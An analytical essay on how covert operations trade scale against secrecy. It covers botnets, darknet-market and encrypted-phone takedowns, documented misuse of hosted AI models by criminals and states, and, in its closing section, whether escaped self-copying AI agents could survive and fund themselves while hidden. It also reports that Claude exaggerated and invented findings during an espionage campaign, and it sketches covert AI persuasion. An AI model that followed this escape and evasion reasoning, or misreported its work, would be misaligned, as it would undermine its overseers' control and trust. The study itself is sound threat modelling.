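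These conditions fit the version of the hazard model in which operators who can easily rebuild do better by running large, conspicuous operations. The best way to make botnet operators stay small may be to make recovery harder, for example by arresting them or cutting off their supply of devices, because finding the botnet sooner would achieve little by itself.

The known cases include only botnets that someone found, and even one of those, 5socks, may have operated for almost 20 years before a public report exposed it. These cases therefore cannot show whether running a large botnet is safer or more dangerous than running a small one.

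Running a botnet is also less automated than it seems. Operators still deal with customers, resellers, hosting companies and sometimes manufacturers, any of whom can lead investigators to them. Operators also make mistakes. While investigating NetNut, Lumen found a publicly accessible directory with configuration files for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and scripts that suggested the operators were using AI to write software and manage their systems.

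Hijacked devices are also suited to only some kinds of work. A TV box needs very little computing power to relay a stranger's traffic or join a denial-of-service attack, but running a large AI model takes far more. The size of past botnets is therefore weak evidence about how widely a rogue AI agent could spread.

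## Darknet markets and encrypted phone networks

Botnet operators who rent devices from one another can all lose capacity when police seize a shared supplier. Many other criminals also depend on shared platforms. Some trade on darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal goods and which users reach through anonymising software such as Tor. Others use encrypted phone networks, which sell handsets with private messaging. These services let small illegal businesses deal with people they would never otherwise meet, but they also gather the records of thousands of customers in one place.

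### What a shared platform provides

The illegal businesses Reuter described could not advertise without alerting the police or sue a partner who cheated them. A darknet market eases both problems. Buyers search listings from many sellers and pay in a digital currency, usually Bitcoin. An escrow service, often run by the market itself, holds the money until the buyer confirms the goods have arrived. Buyers then leave reviews, which help later customers decide whom to trust. A seller can reach customers in several countries without employing anyone to find them.

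ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, traced Bitcoin payments to and from 31 darknet markets between June 2011 and July 2019. The markets received $1.99 billion and dealt directly with about 8.4 million users. Each "user" is a group of Bitcoin addresses that software attributed to one owner, so the number of people is uncertain. Several of the researchers worked for Chainalysis, which supplied the data.

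Escrow also gives a market's administrators a reason to disappear with the money, which is called an exit scam. Of the 24 markets that closed during the period, 12 ended in exit scams and nine in police raids, and administrators shut the other three voluntarily.

The features that make a market useful also leave records. Administrators can see orders, along with any messages and delivery addresses that users don't encrypt. Any visitor can read the reviews, so researchers and police can use them to estimate what each seller earns. Bitcoin payments stay on a public ledger indefinitely. Even a seller who takes every precaution depends on the administrators to protect their servers, much as an AI provider's customers all depend on the security of its logs.

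### How police reached the largest markets

Silk Road, the first modern darknet market, opened in 2011, and a Gawker Media article made it famous that year. The FBI closed it in October 2013 and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht, while he was logged in as its administrator. Investigators had infiltrated the site and exploited a fault in how its software was set up. A federal tax investigator had also linked an early online advertisement for the site to Ulbricht's personal email address. In *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, Ladegaard found no evidence in court documents that police had broken the encryption or the anonymising technology.

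The FBI initially put Silk Road's total sales at more than $1.2 billion, but it had converted bitcoins at the wrong rates. Ladegaard thinks the true figure was probably about $100 million. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) cites a later FBI estimate of $200 million.

AlphaBay was much larger, with more than 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers according to the US attorney general. Its alleged administrator, Alexandre Cazes, had left a personal email address in messages the site sent to new users. Police arrested him in Thailand in July 2017 and seized several of the site's servers.

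By then Dutch police were secretly running another market, Hansa. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) recount in *Lost in the Dream?* that the case began with a tip about a server's location. After a yearlong investigation, police arrested Hansa's administrators in Germany and copied its servers in Lithuania. The Dutch then operated the market for 27 days. They turned off the encryption of personal messages, which let them read the delivery addresses sent through the site. Meanwhile the FBI kept quiet about its part in AlphaBay's disappearance, and many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa. Police closed Hansa on 20 July and announced what they had done. The actions against the two markets were together known as Operation Bayonet.

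Hydra, which mainly served Russia and neighbouring countries, had about 17 million customer accounts and 19,000 seller accounts when German police seized its servers in April 2022. The police had begun investigating the previous summer, after receiving indications that the servers were in Germany. The US Justice Department estimated that Hydra had handled about 80% of all cryptocurrency payments involving darknet markets in 2021.

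Police closed another large drug market, Archetyp, in June 2025. *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025) reports that it had operated for more than five years and had about 3,200 sellers and over 600,000 users, who traded drugs worth at least €250 million. Police arrested its administrator, a German living in Spain, and seven other people.

These markets all grew large before police closed them. Silk Road lasted less than three years, while Hydra, many times its size, lasted more than six. In the hazard model's terms, a market's risk does not seem to have risen in proportion to its sales. Location probably mattered more, since Hydra's customers and operators were mostly beyond the reach of Western police until investigators found its servers in Germany.

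### One seizure, many suspects

Records from a seized market can lead to arrests for years. German authorities took over one market's servers and gave investigators abroad what Eurojust called "a trove of evidence", which led to the arrest of 150 buyers and sellers in 2021. German police seized Monopoly Market in December 2021, and its records contributed to 288 arrests announced in 2023, the International Business Times reported.

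In May 2025, the Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs* announced another 270 arrests in ten countries as part of Operation RapTor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested* reported that police had identified the suspects using intelligence from the takedowns of the Nemesis, Tor2Door, Bohemia and Kingdom markets.

Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, also focused on those four markets and Archetyp, and led to 354 arrests. All five markets were offline, but police could still pursue the people who had used them, according to Zorz (2026), in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*. Europol traced payments and coordinated the national cases so that investigators did not pursue the same suspects twice. Police also seized more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency and 5.7 metric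 tons of drugs, according to FBI figures cited by King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*.

This is correlated detection, but the correlation is far from complete. Even if all 354 people had been sellers on Archetyp, police would have caught only about 11% of that market's sellers. The real share must be much lower, because some of those arrested were buyers and others used different markets.

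An invented example shows why a seller might accept this risk. Suppose police seize a market once every four years on average and identify one in twenty sellers each time. Using the market then adds only about 1.25 percentage points to a seller's annual risk of arrest. If police can secretly run the market and identify half the sellers, the added risk is 12.5 points. The danger of a shared platform therefore depends as much on what police learn from each seizure as on how often seizures happen.

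### Phones sold for secrecy

Criminals used encrypted phone networks to coordinate with partners they already knew. The networks carried the messages of whole organisations, so access to one network could expose far more than a list of orders.

EncroChat sold modified phones to about 60,000 users. From 2017, French police kept finding the phones on suspects in organised crime cases, and learned that the company's servers were in France. In April 2020 they began collecting messages directly from the handsets. The company discovered the intrusion that June and told its customers to throw away their phones. By June 2023, European authorities had attributed 6,558 arrests to the operation, equal to about 11% of the number of users, although some of those arrested may never have owned one of the phones.

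Many EncroChat customers switched to Sky ECC, a larger service with about 170,000 users. Belgian, French and Dutch police were already investigating it, and from February 2021 they could follow the messages of about 70,000 users as they were sent. They made large-scale arrests the following month.

The FBI went further with ANOM, which it controlled from the start. After American authorities closed Phantom Secure in 2018, a developer who had sold its phones offered the FBI a replacement he was working on. His contacts distributed the phones, and each message carried a hidden key that let investigators read it. When Sky ECC closed in March 2021, the number of active ANOM users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000. By the time the FBI revealed the operation in June, criminals in more than 100 countries had sent 27 million messages on about 12,000 devices, and police had made more than 800 arrests.

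In all three cases, criminals paid for better security and ended up more exposed. The services protected messages from local police who might seize a single phone or tap a line, but offered little protection once investigators controlled the network. Carrying a distinctive handset was also a reason for suspicion. Users who fled one compromised service tended to choose another well-known one, which police could already be monitoring.

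The messages were especially valuable because they revealed ties that are often missing from data on criminal networks, which makes those networks hard to study. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in garbage out?*, simulated the removal of important members from four recorded networks, including a New York cocaine ring and a group from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The cocaine ring fell apart quickly because it depended on a few central people. The mafia group was less centralised, and breaking it up required almost complete knowledge of its members and ties. Wiretaps rarely provide that, but messages from a phone network can come much closer if the whole group uses it.

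### Where buyers and sellers went

Most research on the effects of takedowns concerns darknet markets, because researchers can see listings, reviews and payments before and after. These studies generally find that sellers move to other markets, though they disagree about how many do.

ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total trade across all the markets recovered within nine days of a closure on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of the number expected without a closure. Users who moved had previously traded a median of $3,883, about ten times the median of $387 for those who did not.

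This recovery may look faster than it was for the people affected. The average includes exit scams and voluntary closures, and losing a small market hardly changes the total. The 85% figure also covers regular users and excludes many occasional ones, since about 38% of all users in the data made only one transaction.

The best-studied police action is Operation Onymous, which closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets in November 2014. Police said they had closed more than 50 markets, but Ladegaard counted a drop from only 19 to 12. The number returned to its earlier level in about six months and had reached 25 by March 2016.

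Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed five large markets for 41 weeks before the operation and 21 weeks after it. Three of the five closed. The researchers measured sales by the number of customer reviews and found that sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, then rose well above their previous level. Prices did not increase, although economists would expect sellers to charge more if they thought their work had become riskier. The data were incomplete and irregular snapshots of the sites, so the researchers relied on long-term trends instead of statistical tests.

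They also checked which sellers were still active on the two surviving markets, Agora and Evolution.

| Where sellers had traded before the operation | Still selling after 4 weeks | Still selling after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

Ladegaard's results seem to contradict the first row. Of 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2 shortly before it closed, 298 kept selling on Evolution and 357 on Agora, so at least 53% stayed in business. Ladegaard suggests that the two studies differ because they covered different markets and used data of different quality. They also seem to have counted different sellers. Ladegaard's total appears to include sellers who already had accounts on the surviving markets, and Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that most such sellers carried on. Most of the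 sellers who vanished had relied on the closed markets alone. Some probably quit, while others may have returned under new names that neither study could trace.

Silk Road 2 took in about $6.6 million a month in total. Its former sellers later earned about $2.7 million a month on Evolution and $2.9 million on Agora. Some of them were probably already earning money on Evolution and Agora, so part of that later income was not new.

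Police operations and exit scams have both caused large drops in the number of seller names on darknet markets. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used monthly data from 39 markets between 2013 and 2015. The number fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a police operation, and by 910 after the Evolution market closed in an exit scam.

Sellers also move predictably. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that about 66% of migrating users went to the same market in the first week, typically the one with the most trade. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* found that sellers' earlier movements between markets predicted where they would go after a police operation. Gathering in one market helps buyers and sellers find each other again, but it also helps police predict which market to watch.

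### The different effect of Hansa

In the Hansa operation, police used this habit against sellers and then told them about it. To see how sellers reacted, van Wegberg and Verburgh examined all 220 sellers who registered on the forum of the rival Dream Market in July and August 2017. They looked up each one in Grams, a search engine that matched sellers across markets by username or PGP key (a cryptographic key sellers use to prove their identity).

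About 50% of the new arrivals had sold on AlphaBay alone, 2% on Hansa alone, and 8% on both. (The paper's text gives 40% for AlphaBay, but its chart and totals imply 50%.) The remaining 40% had no traceable history. AlphaBay sellers began arriving as soon as that market disappeared. After police revealed that they had been running Hansa, the number of identifiable Hansa sellers stopped growing and the number of sellers with no traceable history rose.

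Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these apparent newcomers were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities. A few who tried this gave themselves away, for example by registering a new key with an old email address. About a third of the 131 sellers with a known history had changed their username, key or both.

A seller who starts again loses the reviews and regular customers built up over months or years, giving up some efficiency to become harder to detect. This evidence of the tradeoff is unusually direct but not conclusive. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would have moved in any case. Ladegaard found in earlier work that news coverage of takedowns attracts people who have never sold drugs online. The study also ended less than two months after Hansa closed.

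Other evidence suggests that Operation Bayonet had a longer effect than Operation Onymous. The number of available markets fell from 26 to 17, and Ladegaard found that it was still 17 almost 11 months later. Yet according to ElBahrawy and colleagues, total trade was growing until late 2018, even with fewer markets.

Fear of identification may also explain why payments into Western darknet markets fell by a third after Monopoly Market's seizure became public in May 2023, a drop reported in TRM Labs' *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third*. Monopoly Market had sold only about $1.6 million of goods since 2019, so losing it could not have reduced the capacity of the other markets. The announcement of nearly 300 arrests might have frightened their customers, though TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, did not establish the cause.

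Some sellers keep their reputations when they change markets. Archetyp had encouraged sellers to prove who they were by linking new accounts to their profiles on earlier markets. When it closed, sellers reappeared on forums within hours with proof of their identities, according to the Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. They kept their customers, but proof that reassures buyers also helps investigators connect a seller's accounts.

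### Platforms, sellers and the trade

Police eventually closed Silk Road, AlphaBay, Hydra and Archetyp, but buyers and sellers were usually trading again within weeks. Some people conclude from the closures that large covert operations get caught, which describes the platforms, while others conclude from the recovery that scale is safe, which describes the trade as a whole.

Only seven of the 31 darknet markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied were still open in 2019, although exit scams closed more of the others than police did. The sample consisted mostly of major markets, so it does not show that smaller ones would have lasted longer.

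Sellers often keep trading after a platform closes, particularly if they already sell elsewhere. Their risk depends on what police learn. When a platform is simply shut down, a seller mostly loses time and customers, but police who take control of a market or phone network may obtain names, addresses and years of messages.

The trade can recover even when none of the original sellers do. In December 2014, Dutch police arrested a man who sold the drug MDMA as HollandOnline and earned about $11,800 a week on Agora. Ladegaard compared the weekly income of 18 other established Dutch MDMA sellers before and after the arrest. Their combined weekly income rose by about $7,000, or 59% of what HollandOnline had been earning. Chance or other events could account for some of that increase, since individual sellers' incomes varied widely. But if his rivals did take over his customers, the market recovered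 without any benefit to him. The survival of an illegal trade is therefore weak evidence that any one covert actor can grow safely.

Repeated takedowns may now be limiting the size of platforms as well. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes criminals moving quickly to new markets after a closure. But according to Piracy Monitor's summary of the assessment, general-purpose markets have shown signs of shrinking, and their replacements no longer have time to attract many users. Smaller platforms that specialise in one kind of crime are gaining ground. Miller (2026) reports in *Crimenetwork's Second Takedown* that Crimenetwork, a German-language market, came back after police closed it in late 2024 and attracted about 22,000 users before they closed it again. If this pattern holds, enforcement has made it harder for buyers and sellers to gather in one place, though it has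 not stopped the trade.

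## How AI changes the costs of scale and secrecy

Darknet markets and encrypted phones helped criminals work with other people. AI can do some of those people's work, so a covert actor may need fewer of them. But most known cases of covert actors using AI involve hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, and the provider can usually see what its customers ask for. Someone who replaces an accomplice with a hosted model has one fewer person who could inform on them, but the provider may keep records of their requests.

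### Software in place of accomplices

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its AI model Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

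The group's members chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to attack and what to steal. Anthropic estimated from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

If people would otherwise have done all the work, Claude cut the human labour by a factor of five to ten, so a job for ten people might need only one or two. With fewer people involved, there are fewer who could quarrel or give information in exchange for leniency. Reuter thought this risk helped keep illegal businesses small.

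Some operators now work alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist pursued 42 targets and got into at least 14. Anthropic thought this would previously have taken a team.

Fraud that depends on human contact is harder to automate. A Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play fake singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which chatted with at least 25,000 people. But Claude could not make live video calls, so the company also paid real people to appear on the apps, about one for every three personas. If that ratio held throughout, the company paid roughly 1,600 people, any of whom might have become suspicious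 and reported the scheme.

AI can also make a large group easier to manage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. An organiser who saves money this way might hire more people, so criminal groups may not shrink even though AI reduces the number of accomplices needed for a given job.

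### Cheaper variation between messages

AI makes it easy to write many versions of the same message, which weakens detection methods that rely on repeated text. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) also warns that poor grammar is no longer a reliable sign of fraud. But messages from one source can still share features other than their wording.

According to Anthropic, the French advertising agency LKM Company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which showed Anthropic that somebody was coordinating them. The sites also shared hosting, so investigators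 could connect all of them to one operator.

This was correlated detection, as in the earlier example of ten linked cells. The agency had varied the articles' tone, but their timing and hosting still linked the sites. Varying timing and hosting too would have required more work and reduced central control, offsetting some of what the agency saved on writers.

The articles also attracted few readers, as did most of the influence operations Anthropic found. The operations that reached the most real people used state radio and television, which already had an audience. OpenAI saw some AI-written posts receive tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular. Thousands of unread articles add little to an operation's efficiency. A fake account still needs time to build a following, and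 the platform can find it during that time.

### Faster work

An operation that finishes sooner is less likely to be caught if its hazard rate, the rate of detection per unit of time, stays the same. For example, an intrusion that takes 20 days at a hazard rate of 10% a day has about a 14% chance of finishing undetected. If AI shortens the intrusion to half a day, the chance rises to 95%. But if working 40 times as fast also raises the hazard rate 40-fold, the chance falls back to 14%.

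Some intrusions have become very quick. Anthropic reports that one criminal went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating a method that had worked once. Repeating the method saved the group time, but it also meant that one victim's findings could help protect the others.

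Speed can be a warning sign too. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers sent Claude thousands of requests at peak times, and Claude sustained several operations per second, which no human team could do by hand. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, though only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

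The group also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Checking takes time and people, so the labour saving may be smaller than the 80% to 90% estimate suggests.

Such extensive automation was unusual among the attackers Anthropic caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The study also included only accounts with enough recorded detail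 to classify.

### Rebuilding from written instructions

AI may make a bigger difference after defenders find an operation. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, describes a lone Russian-speaking criminal who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. When firewalls and antivirus programs began blocking the computers' connections to his command server, he decided to move to a new one. He asked Google's Gemini, running as an AI agent, to summarise how the old system worked. He then told it to study the migration instructions, and six minutes later the new server was running.

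The full recovery took longer than the title suggests. When the operator returned from a break about an hour and a half later, none of the clinic's computers had connected to the new server. Gemini eventually found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic, and the operator shut it down. He regained control of all the computers two hours and 40 minutes after he started.

In one criminal operation, three text files totaling about five kilobytes contained what a new AI session would need to restore the operation on another server. Trend Micro argues that this work once required someone with years of experience, but that both the server and the operator can now be replaced. The operator could also send the files to other criminals in a single message.

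But this was a planned move made while the old server was still available, not a recovery from a takedown. If defenders had also removed the malware from the clinic's computers, the files would not have restored access. Eight computers are far fewer than the millions in the largest botnets, whose operators have to replace domain names, suppliers and infected devices as well as software.

If AI does make recovery cheaper, operations could grow much larger under the hazard model. In the earlier version with rebuilding, each shutdown cost the operator 10 and the best size was 50. Halving the cost to 5 would double the best size to 100, and the operator would then accept a shutdown about every five weeks instead of about every five months. AI could therefore lead to larger, more conspicuous operations without making them harder to find.

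A Russian espionage operator whom Anthropic connects with the hacking group Midnight Blizzard used AI agents to check whether security products recognised his malware and to rebuild it when they did. Anthropic warns that this might let attackers replace detected malware faster than defenders can write new detection rules. Trend Micro recommends looking for behaviour that stays the same when the code changes, such as an infected computer contacting its command server at regular intervals.

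### Conversations as evidence

People who use AI have to tell it what they want, usually in writing. Trend Micro learned about the clinic botnet from 200 logs of the operator's sessions with Gemini, covering about a month. The logs included his questions, in plain Russian, about which computers were online and what files were on the doctor's machine, as well as his plans for other crimes, including a telephone fraud against elderly people. He worked alone, so the police had no accomplices to question or overhear, but the logs contained more detail about his work than most wiretaps would.

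Some users reveal who they are. Anthropic found Iranian propagandists who disguised their location with VPNs, which route internet traffic through other countries, but named their institutions and jobs in their conversations with Claude. In the Cambodian case, a few users identified themselves as scam workers, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

A careless user can expose people who never used the model. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked the chatbot to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described efforts to harass dissidents and influence foreign politics. These efforts involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to the reports.

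In October 2025, the same user had asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but within weeks the user asked it to edit a report showing that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found matching posts on several websites. The campaign seems to have achieved little. The most popular image OpenAI found on one of the sites had 108 views, and according to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

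Even minor use of AI can expose a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who mainly had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel. OpenAI followed the links to the institute's website and found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copies of work published elsewhere. None of the articles on the site came from OpenAI's models, so using ChatGPT for promotion could expose the operators' main work even if they did that work without it.

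These records are not always accurate. OpenAI could not confirm how much money the Cambodian scammers made, because most of its evidence was what they had typed. In the espionage campaign, Claude falsely reported success, which misled the attackers and would mislead an investigator just as easily. The records are most useful when they contain something investigators can check elsewhere, such as the hashtag.

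### Hosted models

An AI provider can sometimes see an operation before it has affected anyone. Social media companies usually discover propaganda after it is posted, whereas Anthropic may see an operator planning a campaign and choosing targets. Providers can also share what they find. A tip from OpenAI about similar activity on its own service led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who was producing political posts in batches of 50.

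However, banning an account does not stop its owner from opening another. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 stories supporting a political party. Another case involved a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform was banned in May 2026 and was working again within days.

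The largest covert use that Anthropic reports came from companies. Anthropic accuses the Chinese technology company Alibaba of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. It could operate at this scale because it could replace the accounts it lost. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of them together.

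Other users steal access instead of opening accounts. The French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model, for a month. The provider could still see the requests, but they appeared to come from the keys' real owners. Stolen keys therefore offer anonymity more than concealment. An owner who notices unexplained use can also cancel them.

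Criminals can also buy access to AI from one another. Rapid7 found that most underground AI services were repackaged versions of existing models or stolen accounts. Buyers have to trust the seller as well as the original provider. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details.

### Models on the user's own machines

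A covert actor can avoid the provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No AI company can then see the requests or ban the user.

In a case from Mali, a consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local computers with a local model, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, the ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the system already in use.

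Open-weight models seem to be weaker than the best hosted ones. According to OpenAI, the Chinese "cyber special operations" used locally run versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic accuses the makers of both of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models, which they would have had little reason to do if those models were already as good as Claude.

But a covert actor needs only a model that is good enough for the job. If open-weight models can now match the version of Claude that the Chinese espionage group used in September 2025, a similar group with the necessary hardware could run a comparable campaign without any AI provider seeing it.

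Hardware is the main cost of self-run models. Running many copies of a large model takes far more compute than a home computer has. Someone who rents hardware depends on a cloud company, which may keep records and can close the account. Buying it takes money up front and a place to keep the machines. These costs matter less to an intelligence service than to a lone criminal, so self-run models may help states hide more than they help small groups.

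Yet actors who could use local models do not always do so. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT through VPNs to write posts criticising American technology policy. Capable Chinese models were available to them, and OpenAI could not determine why they chose an American one. They may have preferred its English, or they may have considered a ban too minor to worry about, in which case the risk of detection gave them little reason to give up efficiency.

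### Covert persuasion

An AI system that secretly tries to change people's opinions faces a different form of the tradeoff, because the people it wants to influence are also the ones who might notice. Language models can persuade people when they argue openly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

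Hiding an attempt to persuade people might weaken it, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation with a chatbot that openly tries to persuade users about an economic policy moves opinion by 10 points. A second chatbot hides its purpose and argues against its users' views only when the policy comes up. After several weeks, it has moved opinion by 1 point. Its smaller effect could be due to the secrecy or to how much it discussed the policy.

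Secrecy may not account for all of the 90% reduction in effect, because the two chatbots also differ in how much they argue. The open conversation is devoted to persuasion, while users who rarely discuss economic policy would encounter few of the covert chatbot's arguments. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the covert chatbot with one that argued just as rarely but disclosed its purpose.

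Some evidence suggests that disclosure alone makes little difference. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelling a message as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, even though most participants believed the label. But the label told them only who had written the message. People might react more strongly if they learned that a seemingly neutral assistant had been trying to change their minds for weeks.

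In practice, an operator may have to keep the intensity low to stay hidden, because a chatbot that raised economic policy in every conversation would probably make its users suspicious. In that case the weaker effect is still a result of secrecy. The operator could try to compensate by reaching more people. With the invented numbers above, the covert chatbot would have to reach ten times as many people, and talk to them for weeks, to produce the same total change in opinion. Only someone who controlled a popular chatbot could easily do that, and each additional user might notice the pattern.

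### Which costs fall and which rise

The clearest saving from AI is in labour, since one person can now do work that used to require several. An operation therefore has fewer wages to pay and fewer people who could inform on it. Writing different versions of a message also takes very little effort now, but this helps an operation stay hidden only if nothing else connects the messages.

Covert actors are now more exposed through their suppliers and written records, at least when they use hosted models. A provider can compare thousands of accounts and find connections that no single victim could see. Actors who run their own models avoid this, but part of their cost shifts to hardware, and they may still create revealing files and logs.

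No one knows whether AI makes covert operations harder to detect overall. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but the number it missed is unknown. Most of the known cases come from AI companies, which see only their own customers. Groups that use only local models are largely missing from the record, and they may be the best hidden.

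There is even less evidence on faster recovery. The clinic botnet's timeline is detailed, but it covers one small operation and does not show how quickly a large one could recover after police had seized its servers and arrested some of its members. These cases also do not show how long AI-assisted operations survive compared with similar ones that do not use AI, so they cannot be used to estimate AI's effect on the hazard rate.

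## Whether escaped AI agents could grow while hidden

In nearly all known cases of covert AI use, people paid the bills and opened the accounts. An AI agent that had copied its own weights out of its developer's control would have to do this itself. It could operate without accomplices, but it would need chips to run on and money to pay for them, and every new copy would need more of both. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent could spread widely before someone stopped it.

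### More labour and more exposure

In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris argued that an AI able to copy itself, support itself and adapt might be impossible to remove, because one surviving copy could start spreading again even if defenders cleared every cloud provider. He put the chance of a gradual loss of control at 60% if such an agent could also hide and resist shutdown.

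Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, found the threat from escaped AI agents unconvincing unless the AI was superintelligent. Rogue agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend millions of dollars, they would resemble a big criminal organisation, and the authorities would have many ways to detect them.

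Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that rogue agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo answered that more labour would make them easier to detect and shut down. He thought it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. Greenblatt doubted that compute would be so easy to restrict.

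Hjalmar Wijk, a third researcher, argued that agents of roughly human ability could be very hard to eliminate if they worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. He compared them to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have often survived expensive efforts to destroy them. But he conceded to Ngo that the world could keep rogue agents away from most of its chips, and that their position would worsen as companies handled new chips more carefully. He did not claim that such agents could compete with a well-funded company or cause a catastrophe.

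Ngo was mostly arguing about how large a rogue population could grow, and Wijk about whether anyone could reduce it to zero. Both could be right. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the survival of a self-copying agent as a race, in which it persists if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the first term is the rate at which copies produce new ones and the second is the rate at which defenders remove them.

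Suppose, using invented numbers, that on average each copy makes another every 30 days and defenders remove each copy after 60 days. The population then doubles about every six weeks. A population that starts from a single escaped copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, because defenders may find the first few copies before they spread. If ten copies are running and defenders have to find each one independently, that chance falls to about one in 1,000. Defenders therefore gain a great deal from finding the first copy quickly.

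If Ngo is right that a larger population is easier to detect, each copy might last only 30 days by the time there are 1,000. In that case, growth would stop at 1,000, because defenders would be removing copies as fast as new ones appeared. A population of that size might be too small to rival an AI company, and it would also be a long way from elimination, as Wijk expected. But defenders would be removing about 33 copies a day, so the population would hardly be hidden and would survive through resilience, like the largest botnets.

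### What an escaped agent would need

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that pays for its own operation and keeps running without human help. They describe four levels of independence. A first-level agent depends on a sponsor, while a second-level agent covers its own costs but can still be shut down through its host. A third-level agent survives by copying itself, and a fourth-level agent can also adapt its methods to changing conditions.

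To reach the second level, an agent has to earn at least as much as it spends on running its model, using other services, renting computers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 12 posts an hour, at about ten cents each. If the agent had cost about $1 an hour to run, the rate the maker of one efficient model has advertised, it would have spent about $168 and kept only about $32. An agent that relies on such poorly paid work has to do a lot of it, and the platforms it uses can see the volume.

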